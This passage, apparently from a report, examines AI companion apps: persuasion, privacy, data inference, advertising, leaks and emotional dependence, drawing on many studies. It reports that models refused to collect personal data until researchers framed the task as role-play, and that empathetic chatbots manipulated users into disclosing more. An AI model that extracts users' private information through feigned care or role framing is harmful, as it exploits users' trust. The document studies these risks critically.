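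Researchers also cannot ethically cause serious losses, so most of the decisions they study are small ones involving a petition, a book or a pound. The field experiment covered only one policy, and its participants knew they were in a study. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could also train its model to persuade.

Its reassuring result probably applies better to politics than to shopping or companionship. Someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a book has already raised the subject the sponsor cares about, and a companion app that sells gems can mention them every evening. Familiarity might also make such an app more persuasive. In the field experiment, people who trusted the assistant beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for those who did not, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

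## Privacy: what people disclose, what is inferred and how it is used

Someone who confides in a companion app every evening reveals far more than most participants in the persuasion experiments, who talked with a chatbot once about a subject the researchers had chosen. A chatbot that seems to care may also lead users to disclose things they would otherwise have kept private. The provider usually keeps the transcripts. It may infer facts the user never stated, and it may reuse intimate conversations for other purposes, such as training a model or choosing advertisements.

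Each of these problems can occur without the others. Ruth, the invented user from the first section, told Tom her salary because he asked kindly about her day. If Tom never asked another question, the provider could still infer from what she volunteers and when she writes that she is depressed. Someone could also steal the transcripts, even if the provider never inferred this.

### Contextual integrity

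The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who co-wrote *Online Manipulation*, argues that privacy differs from secrecy. Under her theory of contextual integrity, which she set out in 2004, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Describing a flow requires naming the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. A patient who tells her doctor how much she drinks expects him to tell a specialist. If he tells her employer, he violates her privacy, even though she told him willingly.

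Suppose Ruth tells Tom, her companion chatbot, that she has started drinking alone. She is both the sender and the subject, and the information concerns her health. The recipient seems to be Tom but is actually the company that runs the app, along with any contractors who review its chats. Tom's manner suggests that he will treat what she says as a friend would, using it to understand her and not passing it on. The company keeps to those terms if the app uses the confession to reply more thoughtfully the next day, but breaks them if the app uses it to pick the evenings when she is most likely to buy gems, even though no information has left the company.

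Nissenbaum does not accept that a practice becomes a norm because companies have adopted it, so a provider could not satisfy her by replying that everyone knows apps collect data. She would compare the practice with what people expect in similar settings and ask whether it serves the purposes of the setting. People use a companion for comfort or to think aloud, and they will probably do less of both if they expect what they confide to be used to sell them things. The theory gives less guidance where similar settings have different norms. For instance, therapists keep notes on what people tell them, but people would be alarmed if a friend did the same.

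### Chatbots that ask for personal information

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested whether a chatbot's manner affects how much people reveal. They randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, which combined three freely available language models with four sets of instructions:

- The benign chatbots simply chatted.
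- The direct ones asked for personal information at every turn.
- The user-benefit ones answered the person's question first and then asked.
- The reciprocal ones also offered empathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

The models refused a direct instruction to collect personal details, but complied when the researchers told them to play a role, such as a detective building a profile. Participants chose their own topics and learned the purpose of the study only at the end.

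The last column of the table covers 40 people who gave details that the researchers could show were false, mostly by checking them against the recruitment platform's records.

| Chatbot | Personal information collected | Conversations in which people showed discomfort | Share of the 40 people who gave false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Almost none | Not reported | 7.5% |
| Direct | Most | 33.6% | 40% |
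| User-benefit | About as much as direct | 19% | 42.5% |
| Reciprocal | Less than direct, more than benign | None | 10% |

The benign chatbots rarely asked for anything, so their result mainly shows that people give information when asked. The effect of seeming to care is clearer from comparing the other three. The reciprocal chatbots asked for information about as often as the direct ones and got less, but people trusted them as much as the benign chatbots and saw less risk in talking to them than to the direct ones. One person said that talking to a direct chatbot felt like an interrogation. Zhan and colleagues call reciprocity the clear winner because it obtained mostly truthful answers without arousing suspicion. A company that wants people to keep using its app would probably choose the reciprocal approach too.

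People also disclosed much more in conversation than on a form. When the researchers offered a form that promised a more personalised chat in return for personal details, 24% of people filled in any of it, while more than 90% disclosed something to the three kinds of chatbot designed to elicit personal information. People also gave the chatbots fuller answers. One participant, while discussing siblings, supplied names, addresses, occupations and childhood memories, presumably including some of the siblings' own details.

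Most of what people disclosed was mundane, most often their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health or income. Each person had only one conversation, on a university's website, and was paid for it. The trial therefore shows that a short set of instructions can make a chatbot good at collecting ordinary facts, but it did not test whether months of companionship draw out more intimate ones.

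### Facts the user never stated

People can reveal more in a remark than they realise. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models real Reddit comments and asked for the writers' location, age, income and other attributes. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. One example is a commuter's complaint about waiting to make a hook turn, a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. Removing names and other obvious identifiers gave little protection, because the clues were in the ordinary wording. The researchers also warned of chatbots that would ask seemingly harmless questions to collect such clues.

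The models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, so these results probably understate what is now possible. Inference has also become a normal part of chatbot products. According to OpenAI's FAQ *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company predicts whether someone is under 18 from signals such as when they use ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss. It does this to keep advertisements away from minors, which most people would welcome. But the same kind of analysis could estimate someone's income or state of mind, and users cannot correct an estimate they never see.

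Stored memories show what a provider's software selects to keep. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users in Europe and the United States, who had used their legal right to request their data and then donated it. Only 4% of the memories followed an explicit request to remember something, and ChatGPT saved the rest automatically. The true share of requests may be a little higher, because the researchers searched for fixed words such as "remember". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health information in ChatGPT logs, allowed for misspellings and searched in several languages to avoid missing such requests.

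OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information, such as health or religion, unless the user asks. Yet ChatGPT's memory contained health information for 35% of the participants. Personal data as European law defines it appeared in 28% of memories, and 52% contained something about the person's mental life, such as a fear of failing at major career decisions. That last category is broad, since it includes preferences and goals. A language model labelled the memories, and on a sample of the legal categories it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

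About 84% of the memories closely reflected what the user had said. ChatGPT's memory therefore seems to be mostly a selective record and only occasionally a guess, which makes it more useful to the user and more revealing to anyone else who reads it. Dash and colleagues also built a tool that warns people what a message may reveal and suggests another wording. More than 94% of its rewritten questions avoided the sensitive inference while keeping roughly the same meaning. Such a tool would help someone asking about a medicine, but Ruth would have little reason to confide in Tom if she had to disguise what she said.

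### Training, storage and human readers

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 policies and help pages from six American companies, mostly in their May 2025 versions. All six companies appeared to train their models on consumers' conversations by default.

| Company | Trains on consumers' chats by default | How long it keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Apparently, judging by a notice in its chatbot | Indefinitely |
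| Anthropic | Yes, since September 2025 | Five years, or 30 days if the user opts out of training |
| Google | Yes | 18 months unless the user changes the setting; three years if a person has reviewed the chat |
| Meta | Yes | Indefinitely |
| Microsoft | Yes, except for signed-in users under 18 | For a limited period |
| OpenAI | Yes | Indefinitely |

Every company seems to make exceptions to these rules and keep some chats for longer, mainly to investigate abuse or check quality. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic let users opt out of training, but Meta's and Amazon's policies offered no clear way to do so. Companies usually exclude business customers' conversations from training unless those customers agree.

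Anthropic was the last to switch to opt-out consent. It previously trained on conversations only if users turned the setting on, and now does so unless they turn it off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). According to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*, the company filters or obscures sensitive data and will not use deleted conversations for future training. However, deleting a conversation does not change a model that has already been trained on it, and that training is hard to undo.

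People also read some of the conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI employs hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details first, but it acknowledges that some get through. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review. One purpose of OpenAI's programme is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human, so reducing the risk of manipulation adds to the risk to users' privacy. Asking users before a contractor reads their chats would ease this conflict, although those who agreed might not be typical of all users.

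King and colleagues did not examine companion apps such as Character.AI. Mozilla reviewed 11 romantic chatbots in 2024 and found that ten might share or sell personal data or did not give enough information to rule it out.

### Advertising based on conversations

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*, OpenAI initially charged $60 per thousand views and required advertisers to commit at least $200,000. The test began in the United States on 9 February, for adults using the free version or the cheap Go subscription. By August it had reached Britain, Brazil, Mexico, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

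When a user sends a message, OpenAI's system compares the topic with the available advertisements, factoring in each one's relevance and the advertiser's bid. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a language model that interprets what the person wants from several turns of conversation, not just from keywords. If personalisation is on, the system can also use past chats, stored memory and the person's reactions to earlier advertisements. Turning it off limits the system to the current chat and basic facts such as general location. Users can remove the advertisements by paying for a more expensive subscription or by accepting a lower message limit on the free plan.

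OpenAI promises that advertisers never receive chats, memories, names or email addresses, and that no advertisements appear near conversations about health, mental health or politics. These limits mostly concern information that leaves OpenAI, but advertisers can also send information in. For *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) bought two advertisements to test the system and found that an advertiser can upload a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs. OpenAI matches the list to ChatGPT accounts, and the advertiser can target those people if there are at least 25,000 matches. This minimum makes it hard to single out one person. OpenAI deletes the uploaded files after processing, usually within a day.

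An advertiser can also learn something about a person from a click. Cox could describe the kinds of conversation in which his advertisement should appear. A lender that asks for conversations about falling behind on rent can guess why someone clicked, although OpenAI treats such descriptions as hints and may show the advertisement in other conversations.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI switched on marketing cookies for free users to promote its own products on sites such as Instagram. OpenAI says it shares identifiers such as cookie IDs and scrambled email addresses for this purpose, but not conversations.

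In Europe, OpenAI's policy separates personalised from generic advertising. According to *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026), personalised advertisements may draw on past chats but require consent. Generic ones use the current chat, and OpenAI justifies them by "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Help Net Security) gives the example of someone who asks about mattresses and sees a mattress advertisement. Few people would mind that, but a woman who asks how to furnish a flat after leaving her husband might mind a furniture advertisement more, even though it would also use only the current chat.

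In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use conversations with Meta AI to personalise posts and advertisements across its platforms. People could opt out only by not using the chatbot. A conversation about hiking could lead to advertisements for boots on Instagram, so that, in Nissenbaum's terms, a remark made in one setting would shape what the person sees in another. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea, and Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or sexual orientation to target advertisements.

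### Leaks and court orders

Some companion apps have exposed their users' conversations. In September 2024 someone hacked Muah.AI, a site offering AI girlfriends, and obtained 1.9 million email addresses along with users' prompts, many of them sexual. Because many of the addresses contained real names, the breach linked people to fantasies they had expected to keep private. In 2025 researchers at the news site Cybernews found that the maker of two other companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left a server unprotected, exposing about 43 million messages from more than 400,000 users.

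General-purpose assistants have had different privacy failures. King and colleagues describe how search engines indexed ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link, until OpenAI removed the feature in response to a public backlash. They also cite reporters who interviewed contractors reviewing chats for Meta and identified at least one user from the material.

A court can also require a provider to keep or hand over word-for-word records of conversations, which a friend called to testify about a confession would not have. In May 2025, during a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. That duty ended in September, but the court later ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Most of the people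 who wrote them had nothing to do with the case.

### Does disclosure feed on itself?

Critics of companion apps often describe a loop in which a user's disclosures improve the provider's profile of her, the better profile helps the app influence her more effectively, and that influence leads her to disclose more. If the loop worked, small design choices could have large effects over a year of use.

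Researchers have shown that a person's profile improves when they disclose more about themselves. Dash and colleagues analysed memories from ordinary conversations, and some of those memories included fears and health conditions.

Evidence is mixed on whether knowing more about people makes them easier to influence. Personality profiles made written messages more persuasive, but personal details hardly helped political chatbots persuade people. Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to identify susceptible users, but only in simulation. It is plausible, but still conjecture, that a year of a real user's confessions would help an app sell something to that user.

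Zhan and colleagues showed that the instructions given to a chatbot can increase how much people disclose. But their chatbots had no user profiles, so the trial did not test whether an app with a detailed profile of someone can get them to disclose more. The month-long British trials in the next section also measured self-disclosure. No published study seems to have followed the same people from what they disclose to what is inferred and how it is used.

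Zhan's participants gave false details when the questions felt intrusive, which makes a profile less accurate, and people also run out of new things to confess. Both probably slow this process down. A fair test would give some users of an app stored memory and others none for several months, then compare what each group reveals and buys, and how users feel about those disclosures and purchases. It would also have to measure the benefits, since a companion that remembers a bereavement may give better comfort.

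### What data-protection law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost any use of information about an identifiable person. A company must have a legal basis for each use, such as consent or the need to perform a contract. It must tell people clearly what it does with their data, collect no more than the purpose requires, and not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. People can demand a copy of their data, have mistakes corrected and, in many cases, have it deleted. A company usually needs explicit consent to use information about health, sex life, religion or political opinions.

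In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR's extra protection for sensitive data also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. A companion app that infers depression from late-night messages therefore probably needs explicit consent, even if the user has never mentioned her health.

The best-known application of these rules to a companion app is the Italian data protection authority's case against Luka, the American company behind Replika. The authority blocked the app in February 2023 and fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. According to *AI*, a summary published by the European Data Protection Board, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing personal data through Replika before the block. Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* adds that this included the processing used to develop its language model.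 Luka's privacy policy was also inadequate in several ways. The company said that minors could not use Replika but had no way to check users' ages, and the system it introduced later still had defects.

The decision shows that a regulator can penalise a foreign companion app under ordinary privacy law. But the fine came more than two years after the block and was for fairly basic failures. The authority did not rule on whether a simulated romance is a fair way to obtain intimate information, so a company that improved its privacy policy and checked ages properly could still have the same character ask users the same questions. The authority reserved the right to open separate proceedings on the legal bases for data use throughout the life of the AI system behind Replika.

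The United States has no general federal privacy law. California gives residents the right to see, correct and delete their data, to stop companies from selling it, and to limit the use of sensitive information. King and colleagues count 19 other states with consumer privacy laws, most of them weaker than California's. These laws generally let a company collect what it likes as long as it gives notice, so users have to object if they don't want their data collected.

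### Consent and the duty of loyalty

Privacy law in both places relies heavily on the idea that people can decide for themselves what to share. Critics have long objected that hardly anyone reads privacy policies. King and colleagues had to consult six documents to understand OpenAI's practices alone.

Consent is especially difficult with companion apps because users accept the terms on the first day, before they become attached to the character or know what they will later tell it. By the time they confess something, the app has influenced their willingness to confess. Asking for consent again at that moment would not help much if the request came in the character's voice. Users also cannot consent to inferences they cannot foresee, or on behalf of other people they discuss, such as a manager.

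Some legal scholars therefore want to regulate how companies treat people who trust them, regardless of what those people have agreed to. Jack Balkin of Yale Law School proposed in 2016 that online companies should be "information fiduciaries", with duties like those doctors and lawyers owe their clients. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), argue for a duty not to design products or use data in ways that conflict with the interests of people who trust the company. Under such a duty, an app could use information about Ruth's insomnia to suggest ending the chat earlier, but not to time an offer of gems, even if she had agreed to terms that described the practice.

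Lina Khan and David Pozen argue in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that the comparison with doctors fails. A doctor's income may occasionally conflict with a patient's interests, but a company funded by advertising faces that conflict constantly. Its directors also owe duties to shareholders, who want the revenue. Balkin replies that directors must obey the law while pursuing profit, so a duty to users would take priority. This answers the shareholder objection better than the advertising one. A strict duty of loyalty might forbid the advertising business model altogether, while a lenient one might let companies call themselves trustworthy without changing much.

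Another objection is that nobody can say what a user's interests are. A man who enjoys a jealous virtual girlfriend may not want a judge to decide that it is bad for him. Richards and Hartzog accept that a general duty needs more specific rules under it. Some of these would be fairly easy to write. A ban on using signs of distress to time a sale, for example, would not require anyone to decide what is good for the user, though enforcing it would require an inspector who can see how the app times its offers.

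Judged by contextual integrity, a duty of loyalty also has a gap. The provider would owe the duty to Ruth, who chose to trust the provider, but not to her manager, even though the same transcripts name the manager and describe her temper. The manager might still have rights under the GDPR, but to use them she would first have to find out that the transcripts exist.

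## Emotional dependence on AI

Some people who confide in a companion app's character start to find it hard to do without. Writers on AI call this "attachment", "reliance", "dependence" or "addiction", often interchangeably, although the terms imply different degrees of harm and require different evidence.

### What each term requires

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines emotional reliance as the extent to which people turn to an AI for emotional support, and does not consider it a problem in itself. The paper calls it overreliance when it becomes compulsive, crowds out other people, or leads users to hand over decisions they would otherwise make themselves.

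Attachment is a bond with a particular figure. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) applies four markers of attachment from a theory that psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their parents. Attached people try to stay close to the figure and feel distress when separated from it. They also use it as a safe haven when they are upset, and as a secure base that gives them confidence to do other things. A toddler who falls over in a playground, runs to her father and then goes back to the slide is using him as both.

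Emotional dependence is reliance that continues despite the harm it causes or causes distress when access ends. The psychologist Mark Griffiths lists six signs of addiction: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, alters their mood, takes more and more time, causes withdrawal symptoms when it stops, conflicts with the rest of their life, and draws them back after they try to quit.

The table applies the terms to Ruth, who talks to Tom most evenings.

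| Term | What a researcher would have to observe | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Ruth regularly turns to Tom for comfort | One conversation after a terrible day |
| Attachment | She misses Tom in particular, and another chatbot will not do | Long sessions, which may be entertainment |
| Dependence | She carries on although it costs her sleep or friends, or is distressed when she cannot log in | Fondness for Tom |
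| Addiction | Most or all of Griffiths' signs, lasting for months and seriously disrupting her life | One or two of the signs |

Questionnaires tend to blur these distinctions. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), which develops a scale for bonds with AI, counts agreement with "I regard this AI as my emotional companion" towards emotional dependence, though someone could regard an AI that way without being harmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a much stricter definition, which includes craving, unhealthy submission and self-deception. The same person might therefore be classed as dependent in one study and merely attached in another.

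### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study motivation distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes after he no longer enjoys them. Similarly, Ruth could find Tom's messages repetitive and still reach for her phone at nine every evening.

Retention figures cannot separate the two, so researchers have to ask the same people about both, repeatedly, over weeks.

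### The British trials

Kirk and colleagues ran two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

Each participant talked with one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a freely available model from Meta, that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a list of the same kind, called a steering vector, to capture the difference between replies that invite a social bond and replies that avoid one. They then added a multiple of the steering vector, *v*, to the model's activations, *h*, giving *h* + *λv*. When *λ* is 1, the model jokes, simulates emotion and claims experiences it never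 had. When *λ* is −1, it is cold and formal, and at 0 it behaves as usual. Steering is harder for users to override than a system prompt. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as *λ* rose, and its replies remained coherent.

The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional subjects or British policy, and gave some of the models access to the person's earlier chats.

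The table shows how far the relationship-seeking versions (*λ* above 0) exceeded the relationship-avoiding ones (*λ* below 0). Each measure runs from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
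| Wanting to discuss problems with the AI, and using its advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The relationship-seeking versions' lead in engagement shrank over time, which the first two rows don't show. After the first conversation, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the formal versions, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Slightly more than half of this change came from people finding the formal versions more engaging, and the rest from finding the relationship-seeking ones less so. Developers typically collect ratings for training after a single conversation. A company that chose between the two this way would overestimate how much people enjoy the relationship-seeking version in the long run.

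Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress by how sad participants felt when conversations ended. This sadness grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the growth came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so the approaching end may explain more of it than a steadily deepening bond. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed, particularly by the relationship-seeking versions. In a good friendship, people usually come to understand each other better even as the novelty fades.

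At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once. Those who said goodbye reported much more separation distress than those who did not, though some of the goodbyes were surely politeness.

### More warmth, more attachment?

People found the model most engaging, became most attached to it and had the strongest desire for future AI companionship when its relationship-seeking was set to a moderate level, around *λ* = 0.5. At the maximum setting, they liked the model less and became less attached to it.

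Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the replies of 100 commercial models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking, on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model corresponded to a *λ* of about 0.28, more than halfway from neutral to the level users like most. Training for approval would probably push models towards that level but not far past it, since users dislike anything much warmer.

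Memory did not make the AI more engaging, likeable or helpful, even though participants noticed it. Those whose model could draw on earlier chats rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for those whose model could not. Even without memory, participants rated relationship-seeking versions 13 points more personalised than relationship-avoiding ones, so a warm manner may give people some sense of being known. However, four weeks of short chats left the AI little to remember, and the result may not hold for a companion that has years of them.

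The subject of conversation mattered more. People assigned to emotional subjects relied on the AI about 9 points more than those who discussed policy. They were also more comfortable sharing personal information, by 4 points in the first week and 9 in the last, so disclosure did increase as people spent more time with the AI.

### Did a month of conversation help?

Relationship-seeking AI slightly improved people's mood after each conversation, but the improvement shrank over the month. By the end, it had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection or general wellbeing. The estimate for emotional health was precise enough to rule out all but a tiny effect in either direction (about a twentieth of a standard deviation).

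This result compares warm AI with cold AI, so it cannot show whether talking to either is better than not talking to AI. The closest available comparison is with people who had only one conversation. Participants who had emotional conversations for a month ended up no better or worse off than this group, while those who discussed policy for a month ended up slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may forgo other benefits by spending time on emotional conversations, though they did not assign people to the two trials at random.

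The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the AI rose or fell. Both rose in 45% of people, while 23% showed what they call signals of dependency formation, wanting the AI more but liking it less. That is below the roughly 28% expected by chance if the two trends were unrelated, given that wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%.

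The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more developed this pattern. When people also discussed emotional subjects, as they would with a companion app, there was one more for every 11.

Even this group was not addicted in Griffiths' sense, since there was no evidence that its members had tried and failed to stop, or had lost a job or a friend because of the ten-minute chats. Kirk and colleagues point out that, unlike with most addictions, very high doses put people off, and that they found no clear damage to health. They think displacement, in which heavy use takes time from healthier activities, may describe the risk better.

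### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran the other large experiment of this kind, in which 981 people used ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports that none of these conditions had a significant effect on emotional dependence, problematic use, loneliness or time with other people. But those who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

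The second finding is a correlation, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but let people choose how long to talk beyond the minimum. A divorce might lead someone both to talk to ChatGPT for longer and to score higher on dependence, or someone already becoming dependent might talk longer for that reason. The researchers adjusted for people's initial scores, but they first measured dependence after a week of use, and they could not adjust for events in people's lives during the month. Showing that heavy use causes dependence would require randomly assigning people to different amounts of use.

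An earlier version of Fang, Liu and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reported that using voice instead of text reduced loneliness and dependence after adjusting for usage time. News coverage and later papers may still repeat this finding. The adjustment is risky because the voice itself affected usage time. People used the engaging voice for about six minutes a day and text for a little over four, so someone who used text for six minutes was unusually keen. Comparing that person with an average voice user mixes the effect of voice with the effect of keenness.

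Most participants showed little sign of dependence. The average score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and people used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers asked them to. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, report that more than 60% of the 2,539 people who joined the study did not complete it. If people who disliked talking to a chatbot were more likely to leave, those who stayed would not represent the public.

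One result does suggest that ordinary use can change habits. Participants said at the beginning and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a person or an AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that among those assigned personal topics, preference for a person fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned impersonal topics. Shi and colleagues argue that people come to AI for emotional support by accident. For instance, someone might ask for help with a tense email and end up talking about the colleague who will receive it. If the AI responds well, they are more likely to return with the next problem. However, participants reported only a preference, and preferring AI for personal matters is much weaker than needing it.

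### Emotional use in ChatGPT's logs

Alongside the trial, OpenAI studied how its customers use ChatGPT when nobody assigns them a topic. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, looking for cues such as loneliness, affection or requests for support. They focused on voice mode, which they expected to encourage emotional use, and compared very heavy users with a random sample of other voice users.

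Emotional cues were rare even for most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users studied closely. But they appeared regularly among the most emotionally engaged tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations.

The researchers followed heavy users for up to three months. Most users' conversations changed little, while some became more emotional and others less. The researchers could not tell why from the logs, which do not record events such as a bereavement or a new job. OpenAI also surveyed users and received 4,076 replies. Only a minority of respondents regarded ChatGPT as a friend, and they had more emotional conversations. However, the replies came only from people willing to answer a pop-up.

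OpenAI later estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, a figure cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that share still holds, it amounts to about 1.8 million of today's 1.2 billion weekly users. Some of them may not be dependent, because a classifier that detects affection in messages does not measure effects such as lost sleep.

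### Signs of overreliance in companion chats

Companion apps attract people who want a relationship, so one would expect more emotional reliance there. Nguyen and colleagues read conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were only role-play. They found at least one behaviour related to overreliance in 63% of the 114 conversations.

That figure depends on a broad list of behaviours. The most widespread was treating the AI as a real companion. One user, for example, asked to hear about its life as a spy. The most frequent was sharing details of one's private life, which is the main purpose of a companion app. Stronger signs of dependence were rare. In five conversations, users said they had no need to talk to others. The annotators found only one case of compulsive return, though this is hard to detect from a transcript. As in OpenAI's logs,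 a few people accounted for much of the total, and five conversations contained 61% of the user messages that showed any of these behaviours.

Nguyen and colleagues looked separately for harm connected with the AI relationship, such as distress or lost confidence, and found it in 12 conversations, or 10.5%. Most people with signs of overreliance therefore showed no visible harm, although a user whose marriage is suffering may not mention it to the chatbot.

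In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined whether the risk depends on the AI's role. They extracted 8,207 interactions with AI companions from 248,830 Reddit posts, sorted them into ten roles, and used a language model to look for Griffiths' signs of addiction. The model found that companions most often dominated users' thoughts and routines when they acted as soulmates (32% of interactions) or romantic partners (29%). Disruption to daily life was most common with coaches (25%).

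The coach result may mean that people whose lives are already in disorder look for a coach. The result also depends on how readily the model detects addiction. One user wrote that they were blushing and "completely distracted at work" after sending an AI companion a picture of a burrito. Agarwal and colleagues count this as two signs of addiction, altered mood and preoccupation, but most people who have had a crush would show the same signs. The researchers say they inferred the signs from posts and did not diagnose anyone.

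### When a companion changes or disappears

Distress when access ends is part of the definition of dependence, and it can be observed because companies regularly close or change their products. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, many of the 58 users who answered a researcher's questions described the loss as a death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Replika removed erotic role-play the same year, leaving users with a character that looked the same but no longer behaved as their partner. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and people who had considered the old model a friend protested in a campaign that gained its own hashtag.

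Such reactions seem to go beyond annoyance at losing a product. De Freitas describes surveys in which Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. They also felt closer to it than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships, and they reacted more mildly to its change of model than Replika users did to their app's update.

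*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 such events from 2023 to 2026 and measured the response to 19 of them in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. It compared the two weeks after each event with the previous three months, and used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends. After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11%. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%. The estimate for suicidal thoughts was uncertain enough that there may have been no change.

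Reactions were stronger when the change took away something the relationship depended on, such as a particular model or a form of intimacy, even if the app kept running. Expressions of loneliness rose more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations. The odds were 49% higher in those cases, but the plausible range is 7% to more than 100%.

These figures describe forums, so they can shift when an upset minority posts more often, even if nobody else feels worse. The researchers also generally included a change only if users had complained about it or it had cut off access entirely, so they left out updates that nobody minded.

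Companies made half of the 30 changes for safety, legal or regulatory reasons, including Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors. A measure that protects future users from becoming dependent can therefore hurt users who already are dependent. Companies gave adequate notice in only ten cases and practical help with the transition in eight. Inflection let users of its assistant Pi export their conversations, and the maker of Moxie, a companion robot for children, released software to keep the robot's basic functions working after the company ran out of money.

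### Can attachment to an AI be healthy?

De Freitas argues that attachment to an AI companion can be good for people, and that the danger comes from designs that make support unreliable or make users feel responsible for the AI. People grieve for pets and friends without concluding that they should have avoided them. On this view, the sadness that Kirk and colleagues measured might be a sign of a worthwhile bond.

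If so, users should benefit elsewhere in their lives, as the toddler does when she returns to the slide. Some evidence supports this. In a six-week trial that De Freitas cites, students with a companion app designed for wellbeing felt better and more connected to their university than students who received nothing. The trial does not show that the app was better than, say, a weekly phone call. De Freitas calls the evidence for a secure base the most tentative of the four markers.

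The British trials are evidence against the idea that a warm manner alone provides such a base. Relationship-seeking AI increased attachment without improving wellbeing, and people felt less understood over time. But the researchers scheduled the conversations and chose the AI, a general-purpose model with no training in therapy. People who seek out a companion because they are isolated might gain more, and a benefit limited to them would barely change the average in a sample of the general public.

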